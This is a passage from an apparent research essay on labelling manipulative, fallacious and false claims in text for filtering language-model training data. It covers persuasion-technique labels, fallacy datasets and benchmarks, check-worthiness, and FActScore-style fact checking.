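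If bypassing reason means avoiding it completely, hardly anything qualifies except hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily notice. Their definition could cover a surgeon who says an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate, because the wording makes patients more likely to agree without noticing why. But it does not easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them.

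On Robert Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) discusses in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, manipulators intentionally make someone's attitudes fall short of ideals that the manipulators themselves accept. Two columnists, for example, might try to make readers afraid of a bus lane. One sincerely thinks it will ruin the high street and that fear is the right response, while the other thinks it is harmless. Only the second is manipulating readers on Noggle's account, although the two could publish identical columns.

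The working definition of manipulative text is text that bypasses or exploits readers' judgement. This covers hidden influence and much trickery and pressure, but it leaves these disagreements open, including whether the writer's beliefs matter.

### The argument from devices to manipulation

The case for treating technique labels as labels for manipulation runs as follows:

1. Manipulation works through certain devices, such as loaded language and appeals to fear.
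2. Technique labels mark those devices.
3. Therefore, labelled text is manipulative.

Technique labels cover some manipulative tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. Exaggerating advantages and stoking fear closely match technique labels, and warning someone that friends will disapprove resembles an appeal to popularity. Charm, guilt and sulking have no labels, partly because they occur in personal relationships rather than in news articles.

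A technique label does not show that a text is manipulative, because people also use these devices in ordinary advocacy. Nor is unlabelled text necessarily safe to keep, since some manipulative text uses none of the devices.

### Devices without manipulation

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* uses Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" as its example of repetition. The label is correct, since King repeated the word "dream" for effect. But his listeners could hear the repetition, knew what he wanted and were free to consider his reasons, so none of the definitions of manipulation above gives much ground for calling the passage manipulative.

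The same paper illustrates name calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus emergency "Public Enemy Number 1". The phrase is meant to alarm people, and in 2020 they had good reason to be alarmed. Hennessey, in *The virtues of propaganda*, argues that appeals to emotion have a proper place in public health and security, and cites the climatologist Alan Robock, who thinks that people will respond to the danger of nuclear winter only if someone touches their feelings. On Ross's account, an emotional appeal is defective only when the emotion is inappropriate, as it would be if a health agency frightened people about a trivial risk. An annotator would need to know how large the risk was to tell the two warnings apart.

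A closing speech in court raises a similar difficulty. Imagine a defence lawyer who tells the jury:

> The only witness was drunk. He was drunk when he saw the robber, and drunk when he picked out my client. Can you send a man to prison on his word?

Suppose a defence lawyer tells the jury several times that a witness was drunk. An annotator should mark repetition and doubt whether or not the claim is true. Questioning the credibility of witnesses is part of the lawyer's job, and the jury has a good reason to distrust this one if he was drunk, but the speech is dishonest if he was sober.

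### A one-sided brief without devices

The reverse case is a text that misleads readers in a calm tone and with accurate references. Suppose that traders on the high street circulate this brief:

> Shop takings on the high street fell 12 per cent in March, according to the council's own figures. The bus lane opened on 1 March. In a survey by the traders' association, 23 of 30 shops reported fewer customers. The council should consider suspending the scheme.

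Every statement in the brief is true, and two of its three facts have a source. Like the newspaper column, the brief leaves out the figures for other towns and for April. It also implies, without stating, that the bus lane caused the fall, so most annotators would probably mark nothing.

Whether the brief is manipulative depends on more than its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merely selecting which true information to present might be manipulative. But councillors expect a traders' association to argue for its members, and they can ask the transport department for the other figures. If the same words appeared unsigned in what looked like an independent report, readers would have less reason to look for what was missing.

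The table applies three of the definitions to these cases and to the Syrian slogan.

| Case | Technique labels | Propaganda for the Institute? | Propaganda for Ross? | Hidden influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's speech | Repetition | Yes | No | No |
| The health warning | Name calling | Yes | No | No |
| The closing speech, if the witness was drunk | Repetition, doubt | Yes | No | No |
| The traders' brief | None | Yes | Yes, if the campaign counts as a political cause | Yes, if readers cannot easily find the missing figures |
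| "Premier pharmacist" | Exaggeration | Yes | Doubtful, if nobody expected to persuade anyone | No |

In the first four rows, the technique labels give the opposite result from Ross's definition. These cases are deliberately hard, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary text.

### Technique rates in propagandist and mainstream outlets

Technique labels could still be useful if the devices were more common in manipulative writing. Comparing outlets known for propaganda with others could test this. The 2019 news corpus includes both kinds and has about one label for every three sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* does not give separate rates for the two groups, but it gives average article lengths of 973 words for the propagandistic outlets and 635 for the rest. Even if both groups used techniques at the same rate per word, an average article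 from a propagandistic outlet would have about 50 per cent more labels, so raw counts per article can mislead.

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared propaganda with mainstream news more directly. The propagandist collection contained 12,427 articles from five sites that the rating company NewsGuard and the French agency VIGINUM had identified as propaganda outlets. The sites appeared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The mainstream collection contained 2,371 articles related to the war from established English- and French-language outlets. An automatic classifier found more techniques per article in the propagandist collection, particularly loaded language, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, and appeals to prejudice.

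Article length probably does not explain this result. *Exposing propaganda* (2024), an earlier study of the same material, found that almost all articles under 1,000 characters were propagandist and all those over 10,000 were mainstream. If anything, counting by article made the difference look smaller.

A more serious problem is that the two collections differ in genre. According to *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), 78 per cent of the propagandist articles were classed as opinion and 3 per cent as reporting, compared with 55 per cent and 38 per cent of the mainstream articles. Opinion writers probably use more emotive language than reporters, so the labels may reflect opinion writing rather than manipulation. Comparing only the opinion pieces from each collection would help settle this, but Faye and colleagues give technique counts only for each collection as a whole.

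Mainstream outlets also use many of these techniques. *Prta* (2020) describes a system that automatically tags news articles and compares the BBC with Fox News on gun control. The BBC relied heavily on labelling and doubt, while Fox News favoured flag-waving and slogans more. A broadcaster that reports accusations and questions politicians' claims will naturally produce text that fits the definition of doubt.

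This overlap makes "persuasion techniques" a better name for the labels than "propaganda techniques", because an annotator can mark repetition in King's speech without accusing him of propaganda. *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* used the newer term for the 18 techniques of the 2019 corpus, though it still described its purpose as making citizens aware of propaganda. The SemEval competitions of 2021 and 2023 also adopted the newer term, but *ProBel* still has a propaganda label.

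### Density and combinations of techniques

A defender of the labels could reply that one device proves little, but a high concentration is suspicious. *Prta* accordingly scores articles by the share of the text marked, so a long report that uses the word "reckless" once scores lower than a page of abuse.

The score is less helpful for short, emphatic texts. "Public Enemy Number 1" makes up four of the eight words in the health headline, or 50 per cent, which is close to the 53 per cent for the bus-lane column. The traders' brief scores zero. Raising the threshold would keep more news reports, but it would still remove some speeches, warnings and campaign leaflets, whether honest or not.

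Combinations of techniques might be more informative than single ones. Name calling together with an appeal to fear and a false dilemma looks worse than any of them alone, and a program could learn which combinations are typical of propaganda. Faye and colleagues tried something similar by training a small program to distinguish the English articles in their two collections, using the count of each of the 23 techniques and the article's vocabulary, genre and topic.

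On test articles from unfamiliar sources, the program's F1 was 88.4 out of 100 with the detailed counts, but it fell to 31.4 when the researchers replaced the 23 techniques with six broad groups. Even the higher score is not impressive, because about 79 per cent of the test articles were propagandist and a program that always answered "propaganda" would have scored about 88.5. The researchers divided the data in four ways, and the program with detailed counts scored between 81.7 and 88.4, never beating that figure.

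The program scored lowest when its mainstream training articles came from left-leaning outlets and its test articles came from right-leaning ones. Faye and colleagues therefore recommend a politically varied training set. A developer who filtered a corpus with such a program would need to check that it did not remove one side's opinion pieces more often than the other's.

### Labels for factual support, intent and covertness

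Further labels could record what the technique labels leave out. Factual support is the easiest to study, because *Propaganda Forensics* already reports annotators' judgements of it in about 100 French articles, some propagandist and some mainstream. The annotators found adequate sources in 35 per cent of the propagandist articles and 80 per cent of the mainstream ones. They marked false information in up to 30 per cent of the propagandist articles and in none of the mainstream ones.

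These differences are large, but a filter could not rely on them alone. Suppose 100 articles in a collection of 10,000 are propagandist and the same rates apply. Removing every article without adequate sources would discard 65 propagandist articles and 1,980 others. The false-information label looks more precise, but it would miss at least 70 of the 100 propagandist articles. It might also be less precise than it looks, because a sample of about 50 mainstream articles could contain no cases even if the true rate were as high as about 6 per cent.

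Labels for factual support would help in judging the health warning and the closing speech, since an annotator could check the size of the risk or the evidence that the witness was drunk. They would not flag the traders' brief, which is accurate and mostly sourced. They could also count against honest advocacy about values. King could not cite a source for a hope, and a columnist who thinks a law is cruel may have few factual claims to support.

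A label for intent would come closer to several of the definitions, including Noggle's, and would separate the sincere columnist from the cynical one. But if both write the same column, the text contains no evidence of which writer is sincere. Annotators would have to guess, and they may be quicker to suspect bad motives in opponents than in writers they agree with.

Intent would not settle every case even if annotators could discover it. Hyska argues that a media system can produce propaganda without anyone intending it, for example when newsrooms adjust their coverage to attract advertisers and stay on good terms with official sources. The purpose of a work can also change. Ross points out that Richard Wagner did not write his operas for the Nazis, who later used them as propaganda. A permanent label on a document would not reflect such changes.

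Covertness may be easier to judge, at least in part. An annotator could record whether a document discloses who wrote it and whose interests the writer represents. The traders' brief would then get one label if it appeared under the association's name and another if it appeared anonymously. Recording disclosure would not help with open pressure, such as guilt trips, and plenty of anonymous writing is harmless.

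Annotators would also fail to label the most successful concealment. Ross describes how Britain's Ministry of Information organised well-known writers, including H. G. Wells and E. M. Forster, to produce propaganda for the Allies, and how some of the writers it recruited made the work look like their own initiative. An annotator with only the text would have recorded a named author openly giving an opinion.

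## Logical fallacies

Annotators use technique labels to mark how a writer words a claim, whether or not the claim is justified, and fallacy labels to mark faulty reasoning. If they could apply fallacy labels reliably, those labels might distinguish a misleading columnist from an honest campaigner who writes just as emphatically.

### What counts as a fallacy

An argument has a conclusion and one or more premises meant to support it. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. By this definition, a false statement, an insult or a slogan is a fallacy only if it is part of such an argument. An argument can have a false premise without being fallacious. The defence lawyer's closing speech, for example, would be dishonest if the witness was sober, but its conclusion would still follow from its premises.

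Entailment is a very strict standard for everyday reasoning. Helwe and colleagues accept the argument that people should wear masks on public transport in a pandemic because they could otherwise get infected, though someone could admit the risk and still reject the conclusion. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) distinguishes formal fallacies, which break a rule of logic whatever the subject, from informal ones, which depend on meaning and context. "If it rains, the ground gets wet; the ground is wet; so it rained" is a formal fallacy. Most labels in the datasets are for informal fallacies, so annotators need a standard other than entailment to decide when a reason is good enough.

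### Critical questions for an appeal to authority

In *Media Argumentation*, the philosopher Walton (2007) argues that everyday arguments follow recurring patterns, called schemes, each with its own set of critical questions. If an argument fits its scheme and good evidence supports its premises, the listener should provisionally accept the conclusion. The listener can then ask a critical question, and the speaker must answer it adequately or give up the argument.

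The scheme for an argument from expert opinion is roughly "this person is an expert on the subject and says that A is true, so A is probably true". Arguments of this form can be sound or fallacious. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a climate argument that is sound when it cites a named climatologist but fallacious when it cites a talk-show host.

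The usual list for this scheme has six questions. The table applies them to the columnist's sentence "Every serious economist opposes the scheme."

| Critical question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does the source know? | The columnist names no economist, so readers cannot tell. |
| Is the claim within the source's field? | Partly. Economists can judge the effect on trade, but road safety is outside their field. |
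| What did the source actually say? | The columnist quotes nobody, and "opposes" could mean anything from doubts about the cost to outright rejection. |
| Is the source trustworthy? | Readers cannot check unnamed people for bias. |
| Do other experts agree? | "Every" implies that they do, but "serious" allows the columnist to dismiss any economist who disagrees. |
| What evidence supports the opinion? | The columnist gives none. |

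The appeal is weak as it stands. If the columnist had linked to a survey in which nearly all transport economists opposed the bus lane and gave their reasons, the same sentence would be a slightly exaggerated summary of good evidence. An annotator may therefore have to check the rest of the document, and sometimes sources outside it.

Walton's procedure also suits conversation better than print. A newspaper reader cannot question the columnist, so an annotator has to decide which questions the columnist should have answered. *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) calls Walton's questions useful but fairly unsystematic, which makes them hard to turn into labelling rules.

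Some label definitions leave out the questions. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, briefly define appeal to authority as using an authority figure or a group consensus to support a thesis, a definition that also fits the sound climate argument. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) instead uses the label "irrelevant authority", which applies only when the authority lacks relevant expertise.

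### The main datasets

The table lists the main collections. The counts for the first four come from a survey of datasets by Ramponi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Material | Labelled items | Fallacy types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (2017) | Question-and-answer pairs from a game | 909 in English | 5 |
| LOGIC (2022) | Examples from educational websites | 2,449 | 13 |
| LogicClimate (2022) | News articles on climate change | 1,079 | 13 |
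| US election debates (2022 and 2023 versions) | Transcripts from 1960 onwards | 1,628 and 1,989 | 14 and 6 |
| MAFALDA (2023) | Reddit comments, debates and items from both LOGIC sets | 203 spans in 200 texts | 23 |
| FAINA (2025) | Italian posts on Twitter | 11,064 spans in 1,440 posts | 20 |

Habernal and colleagues built Argotario, a game in which the fallacies occur in answers to questions. Jin and colleagues collected LOGIC mostly from quiz sites, and took LogicClimate from articles on Climate Feedback, a fact-checking site. Some of LOGIC's 13 classes combine several fallacies. Papadopulos and colleagues found slippery slope (predicting an unlikely chain of consequences) in the hasty generalisation class, for example.

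Helwe and colleagues started with 9,745 texts from earlier collections, discarded the existing labels and labelled 200 texts from scratch. The work took 130 person-hours, and 63 of the 200 contained no fallacy. FAINA, the dataset by Ramponi and colleagues, covers posts about migration, climate change and public health. Half of its labels are for loaded language, appeals to emotion or name calling. Helwe and colleagues would not count most of these as fallacies unless they were part of an argument, so the two datasets partly measure different things.

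Agreement between annotators is mostly moderate. Helwe and colleagues cite alphas of 0.46 to 0.60 for the 2022 debate labels and a kappa of 0.515 for a Reddit collection with eight fallacy types. Agreement was higher on the narrower task of identifying personal attacks alone, with a kappa of 0.79. FAINA's two annotators reached a gamma of 0.62 for spans and 0.54 for spans with labels, but only after discussing their differences, so these scores are most fairly compared with the propaganda corpus's score after consolidation, about 0.6. MAFALDA has no comparable figure because its annotators chose the labels together.

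### Textbook examples and real text

The mistake in a textbook fallacy is usually explicit. In one LOGIC example, a student passes every exam while wearing a certain necklace and concludes that the necklace is the cause. Real text often leaves the conclusion unstated, as the bus-lane column does.

Early programs were poor at detecting fallacies in real climate text. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) reports that the best F1 scores in two 2022 studies were 0.21 (Jin and colleagues) and 0.29 (Alhindi and colleagues). Its own specialised classifier scored 0.73, but on different data with different labels.

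Papadopulos and colleagues had a model extract short patterns from LOGIC, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven", and gave them to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. For the classes that LOGIC shares with a Reddit dataset, o4-mini correctly labelled 89.1 per cent of the LOGIC examples and 84.7 per cent of the Reddit comments. For the classes that LOGIC shares with the election debates, its accuracy fell from 83.7 per cent on LOGIC to 65.5 per cent on the debates.

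That drop occurred partly because the patterns came from LOGIC. With patterns from the debates, accuracy on the debates rose to 74.1 per cent, and with similar labelled examples instead of patterns it reached 81.7 per cent. Even the higher figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "emotional language" would get 62.5 per cent of the debate test set right.

On all 13 LOGIC classes, o4-mini again had the best result, 74.2 per cent, when the prompt included both patterns and examples. With only the names of the fallacies, it scored 61.7 per cent. Newer models may do better. But these tests mostly involve naming the fallacy in a short text that contains one, while a filter must first find the fallacy. On FAINA, the best program scored an F1 of only 33.3 out of 100 for marking the fallacious spans and naming their types.

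Some of the answers counted as errors may be plausible. Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini for the five patterns that best matched each LOGIC example. The first choice led to the official label in 66.7 per cent of cases, and at least one of the five did in 88.5 per cent. In one example, a doctor defends a treatment by saying it has long been standard practice in the department. The official label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini's first choice, an appeal to popularity, is also plausible.

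### MAFALDA accepts several labels

Helwe and colleagues designed MAFALDA for cases where more than one fallacy label is defensible. For example, a speaker might predict that a candidate will win the New Hampshire primary again because he won the last one. The speaker may be assuming a causal link that doesn't exist, which is false causality. Or the earlier win may help by making the candidate better known, and the mistake is to ignore everything else, which is causal oversimplification. MAFALDA accepts either label here, and roughly three in ten of its spans have more than one accepted label.

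The scoring gives partial credit for overlapping spans, much as in the propaganda competitions, but it accepts any label in a span's accepted set and counts only the best match for each span. If the set includes "no fallacy", marking the span is optional, so recall excludes that span.

Suppose the accepted labels for the sentence about economists are "appeal to authority", "appeal to popularity" and "no fallacy". A program that gives the sentence either fallacy label gets full precision for it, and a program that gives it no label loses no recall. Only a program that gives it another label, such as "straw man", loses precision.

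Four volunteers labelled 20 of the texts, so that Helwe and colleagues could compare people with models:

| F1 | Fallacy or not | Three broad groups | 23 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, on 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5, on all 200 | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| Random labels, on all 200 | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

The volunteers did better than GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, but they rarely matched both the span and the type, even when several labels were allowed. Some needed up to four hours for the 20 texts.

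The volunteers agreed even less with each other. When one volunteer's labels served as the standard, the average F1 for fallacy types was between 0.093 and 0.144. Helwe and colleagues take this as evidence that their own labels are better. They may be right, but a standard that accepts several answers is also easier to match.

### Disagreement as information

Ramponi and colleagues go further and keep each annotator's labels separate. FAINA's two annotators worked through the posts in five rounds. After each round they discussed every difference, corrected mistakes and lapses of attention, and kept the other differences. The argument for keeping them is that both readings are reasonable, so choosing one would discard information about how people understand the text.

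Helwe and colleagues give three reasons why careful annotators differ: they notice different implied claims, set different thresholds for what counts as an insult or a threat, and have different background knowledge. The first two support recording differing opinions, but the third is more doubtful. In their example, one annotator reads "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a sensible warning, while another knows that the virus doesn't spread that way and marks an appeal to fear. Here the second annotator has a stronger case, and checking the facts would be more useful than recording both opinions.

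Much disagreement also arises because annotators overlook things, as in the 2019 propaganda corpus. Disagreement is therefore most informative after annotators have had a chance to correct themselves, and that takes time. FAINA took about 380 person-hours for 1,440 short posts.

Suppose four of ten annotators consider the sentence about economists fallacious. A majority vote treats it the same as a sentence that nobody marked. A developer could instead use the share of annotators who marked it, 0.4, as a score. With the weighting method described by Korbak and colleagues, setting R to −0.4 and β to 0.5 gives the sentence a weight of 0.45, so it still contributes to training. A filter that drops text would need a threshold, and it would remove the sentence at 0.3 but keep it at 0.5.

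To label a whole corpus, a program would have to estimate how annotators would disagree. Ramponi and colleagues took a step towards this by training models to predict each annotator's labels separately. A general model's stated confidence would probably be easier to obtain, but it may be a poor substitute, because *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that models remained highly confident in their judgements even when rating fallacious comments.

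### How often programs flag sound arguments

A filter that removes fallacies must also keep sound arguments. In 2023, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested models on 14 handwritten arguments, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven argumentation schemes. According to Singh and colleagues, both trained classifiers and generative models had trouble telling the sound arguments from the fallacious ones.

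Most benchmarks hardly test whether a program can tell a fallacy from a sound argument of the same form. Singh and colleagues examined 183 items labelled as non-fallacious in four datasets, and only three were sound arguments with the same form as a fallacy. The rest were arguments of other kinds or not arguments at all. A program can score well on such data by recognising an appeal to authority, without judging whether the authority is a good one.

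To separate the two abilities, the researchers had a model write sound arguments that matched existing fallacies in topic and scheme but answered the relevant critical question. Human annotators judged 67 of 72 sampled arguments valid. The researchers then compared how often programs flagged these arguments and the benchmark's own non-fallacious items as fallacies.

| Program | Benchmark's non-fallacious items flagged | Matched sound arguments flagged |
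|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the benchmark | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. When asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it contained, all three general models flagged the matched arguments less often than the benchmark's own items. The matched arguments are also artificial, so Singh and colleagues warn against treating 58.9 per cent as the rate to expect in practice. They found only 13 naturally occurring arguments of this kind, and the classifier flagged seven of them. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the classifier labelled it an appeal to the majority.

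In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) selected 502 sound sentences of ordinary web text from the FineWeb and C4 corpora and mixed them with fallacious ones. All nine models tested wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences and missed almost no fallacies. Models that reason step by step tended to do worse. One of them, Claude 3.7, objected that advice for beginners to start with a flat board was too general. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the prompt may have led them to expect fallacies.

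Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on Reddit flagged 5.7 per cent of ordinary non-fallacious comments. If a program made errors independently at that rate, it would have a 44 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one argument in an essay with ten sound ones. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 24.1 per cent, the chance would be 94 per cent. A filter that removed every document with a flag would therefore discard much careful writing because it contained many arguments. Helwe and colleagues advise against flagging any text as fallacious without a manual check, but checking a corpus of billions of documents by hand is impossible.

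## Unsupported and false claims

An argument can be free of fallacies and still rest on invented facts. Labelling individual claims could catch this, but the labels record four different properties: whether a sentence makes a factual claim, whether the claim is worth checking, whether the text supports it, and whether it is true.

### Four properties of a claim

A factual claim is one that evidence could, in principle, show to be right or wrong. It is worth checking if it matters enough to justify the effort. It is supported in the text if the writer gives a source or a good reason for it, and true if it matches the facts, whether or not the writer supports it.

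The table applies these properties to the newspaper column about the bus lane, again assuming that takings did fall, but fell just as much in towns without a bus lane.

| Sentence | Factual claim? | Worth checking? | Supported in the text? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council's reckless bus lane is strangling our high street." | Partly. "Reckless" is a judgement, but harm to trade is measurable. | Yes | Weakly, by one month's takings | Probably not |
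| "Shop takings fell 12 per cent in March." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Every serious economist opposes the scheme." | Partly. The columnist can dismiss any exception as not serious. | Yes | No | Very doubtful |
| "Act now, or there will be no high street left." | It is a demand and a prediction. | Not yet | No | Nobody can know yet |

The one clearly true sentence has no source, so a filter for unsupported claims would treat it like the sentence about economists. The traders' brief gives the same figure "according to the council's own figures", which supports the claim but doesn't affect whether it is true. The sentence would be labelled true in both places, although it is misleading.

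### Choosing which claims to check

Fact-checkers cannot examine every statement a politician makes, so researchers have trained programs to pick out the statements that deserve attention. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018) identifies ClaimBuster as the first such system. Its annotators sorted sentences from US presidential debates into three classes, which *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021) defines as follows:

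- Non-factual sentences are subjective, such as opinions.
- Unimportant factual sentences state facts that are not worth checking.
- Check-worthy factual sentences make claims whose truth the public would want to know.

The published dataset has 23,533 sentences from debates between 1960 and 2016. According to *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020), 101 trained coders labelled them over two years.

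CheckThat!, a yearly competition in automatic fact-checking that began in 2018, started instead from claims that professional fact-checkers had chosen. The organisers corrected the boundaries of each claim and marked every repetition, because fact-checkers normally comment on a claim only once.

Professional fact-checkers differ a great deal in which claims they choose to check. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compares nine fact-checking outlets that analysed the same four debates from the 2016 US election. Of 5,415 sentences, 880 were chosen by at least one outlet, 388 by at least two and only one by all nine. More than half of the 880 were therefore chosen by a single outlet. Some of this variation probably reflects limited time and space rather than different standards, but a program trained on one outlet's choices will learn the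 effects of both.

Volunteers' judgements vary too. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) describes an earlier study in which annotators with a background in natural science agreed with each other about what was worth checking more than those from the humanities and medicine did. The paper therefore proposes labelling only whether a claim can be checked, not whether it is important. A shopkeeper and a national newspaper, for example, would reasonably disagree about the importance of a claim about the shop's March takings.

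The more recent *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for which claims are important enough to check. A claim is check-worthy if it meets at least one of four criteria: it has implications for public welfare, is controversial, could influence opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. Opinions, trivial facts, common knowledge and claims with negligible consequences are not check-worthy, and the paper gives a shop's closing time as an example. The figure for takings would probably qualify as check-worthy, since it could turn readers against the bus lane.

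Hyben and colleagues assembled 123,722 examples in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy. Three small models trained on this data consistently outperformed 15 large language models that received only instructions. The result is encouraging for anyone who needs a cheap labeller, but the way the dataset was built may have helped the small models. In its formal half, every example that is not check-worthy comes from Wikipedia, which the researchers treated as common knowledge, while text from fact-checking articles counts as check-worthy by definition. A trained model could score well there by recognising Wikipedia's style. The separate test in four more languages does not rule this out, because the researchers built it in much the same way.

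CheckThat! has moved on to later stages of fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) still puts check-worthiness at the start of the process, but that year's three tasks are finding the scientific paper behind a social media post, verifying claims about numbers and dates, and writing a full fact-checking article.

The main limitation for filtering is that a check-worthy claim can be true and well supported. A medical textbook makes many claims that matter to public health, so a filter that removed documents with a high share of check-worthy claims would remove it. The label can only reduce the number of claims that someone has to verify.

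### Checking a text claim by claim

The best-known method for grading a whole text is the one that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed for biographies written by language models. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Search a chosen knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia, for passages relevant to each fact.
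3. Judge whether the source supports the fact.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

Splitting sentences into atomic facts is necessary because a sentence can mix accurate and inaccurate information. Sentences by the 2023 version of ChatGPT contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A fact counts as supported if Wikipedia backs it, whether or not the writer gave a source. Each text receives a score between 0 and 1.

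The bus-lane column could be split into seven statements. Suppose the checker can search the council's records and the local press:

| Atomic statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The council has a bus lane. | Supported |
| The bus lane is reckless. | Opinion |
| The bus lane is badly damaging trade on the high street. | Not supported |
| Shop takings fell in March. | Supported |
| The fall was 12 per cent. | Supported |
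| Every serious economist opposes the scheme. | Not supported |
| Without action now, the high street will disappear. | Prediction |

The score is 3/7, or 0.43, if the opinion and the prediction count as unsupported, and 3/5, or 0.6, if the checker leaves them out. Merging the two statements about takings would change the 3/5 to 2/4. The columnist could also raise the score by adding harmless facts, such as the length of the bus lane, because each fact has the same weight.

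Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every fact carries equal weight, that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, and pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88 to 96 per cent of facts, depending on which model wrote the text. Those figures are not corrected for chance agreement. Min and colleagues warn that the method does not suit debatable claims and may not suit human writing that includes intentional or implicit deception, which is the kind of writing a filter for dishonesty would look for.

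Later versions have changed the tools more than the method. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source implementation, uses the same basic steps and assumptions. The numerical task at CheckThat! 2026 concentrates on the third step. For each claim, a model produces 20 lines of reasoning from the same evidence, and competitors train a second program to rank them, then use the verdict from the top-ranked one. This may improve accuracy, but it requires 20 judgements per claim instead of one.

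### Where each step can fail

The splitting step can separate a claim from the words that show how the writer meant it. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a fact-check of a viral story that Microsoft had bought Sony. The article reports the story to refute it, but a splitter that ignored this context would extract "Microsoft bought Sony" and count it against the article. Novels raise a similar problem. If a novel says that a fictional bank manager died at midnight, the statement is neither an error nor a lie, but a checker would mark it as unsupported unless an earlier step had identified the text as fiction.

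Unsupported claims can also be opinions. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements annotators had marked as unsupported in text by PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine, and found that five were subjective. One of the five was a journalist's tribute to an actor, which the model had copied from Wikipedia without attributing it.

The most common problem during the search is finding no evidence. In seven of the same 30 cases, the annotators had rejected a statement, such as a claim that an actor had donated money to charity, because the relevant pages did not mention it. The lack of a mention in a famous person's biography is some evidence against such a claim. It is much weaker evidence against a claim about the takings of one high street, which few sources would report at all. Struß and colleagues note that there may be no counter-evidence for some false claims, so human fact-checkers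 look at where the claim came from and whether the original source supports it.

A search for evidence about a claim can return fact-checking articles that already contain the verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues call such results "leaked evidence". They trained a classifier to detect it and ran it on headlines that earlier researchers had collected as evidence. It marked 14 per cent of the headlines in one dataset and 35 per cent in another as coming from fact-checks. These figures are estimates, because the classifier was right about only 79.5 per cent of headlines in tests. In a third dataset, the evidence for refuted claims came from fact-checking sites and the rest of the evidence came from news outlets, so a program could learn to answer "false" whenever the evidence looked like a fact-check.

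A developer labelling old web pages can reasonably use fact-checks, which are often the best evidence available. But a program that scored well with their help may do much worse on claims that nobody has checked, which are the great majority. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) matched 5,054 sentences from political transcripts against 16,663 claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Only 125 sentences, or 2.5 per cent, could be verified this way, and political speeches attract far more fact-checking than most web pages. Even with the earlier fact-checks in front of them, the three annotators' agreement on the verdicts reached a kappa of only 0.42.

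Claims can also become outdated. A page from March that says "takings are down 12 per cent" was accurate when it appeared, but a checker that searches in May could find that takings have recovered. To judge the page fairly, the checker needs its date and evidence from before that date, but Chrysidis and colleagues point out that search engines' dates are not always accurate. It is also unclear whether a developer should want a verdict based on the evidence available then or now. An old medical article may have been careful and honest, yet a model that learns from it could recommend a treatment that doctors have abandoned. Annotators would have to label "true when written" and "true now" separately.

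Finally, combining verdicts into one score can hide errors in them. Suppose a text has 100 facts, and the checker wrongly accepts ten false ones and wrongly rejects ten true ones. Its score is exactly right, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human average for each of the three models tested, but Min and colleagues caution that the individual verdicts are less reliable. Comparing models requires only the average, but a filter that removes particular sentences depends on each verdict.

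### What it would cost to check a corpus

Human checking is not feasible at this scale. Min and colleagues paid $4 to have each biography checked, and the biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words. At that price, checking the 6.5 billion documents in the Gaperon project would cost $26 billion, even if every document were that short. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening of whole training sets as impractical and prohibitively expensive.

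For automatic checking, the number of searches is

documents × claims per document × searches per claim.

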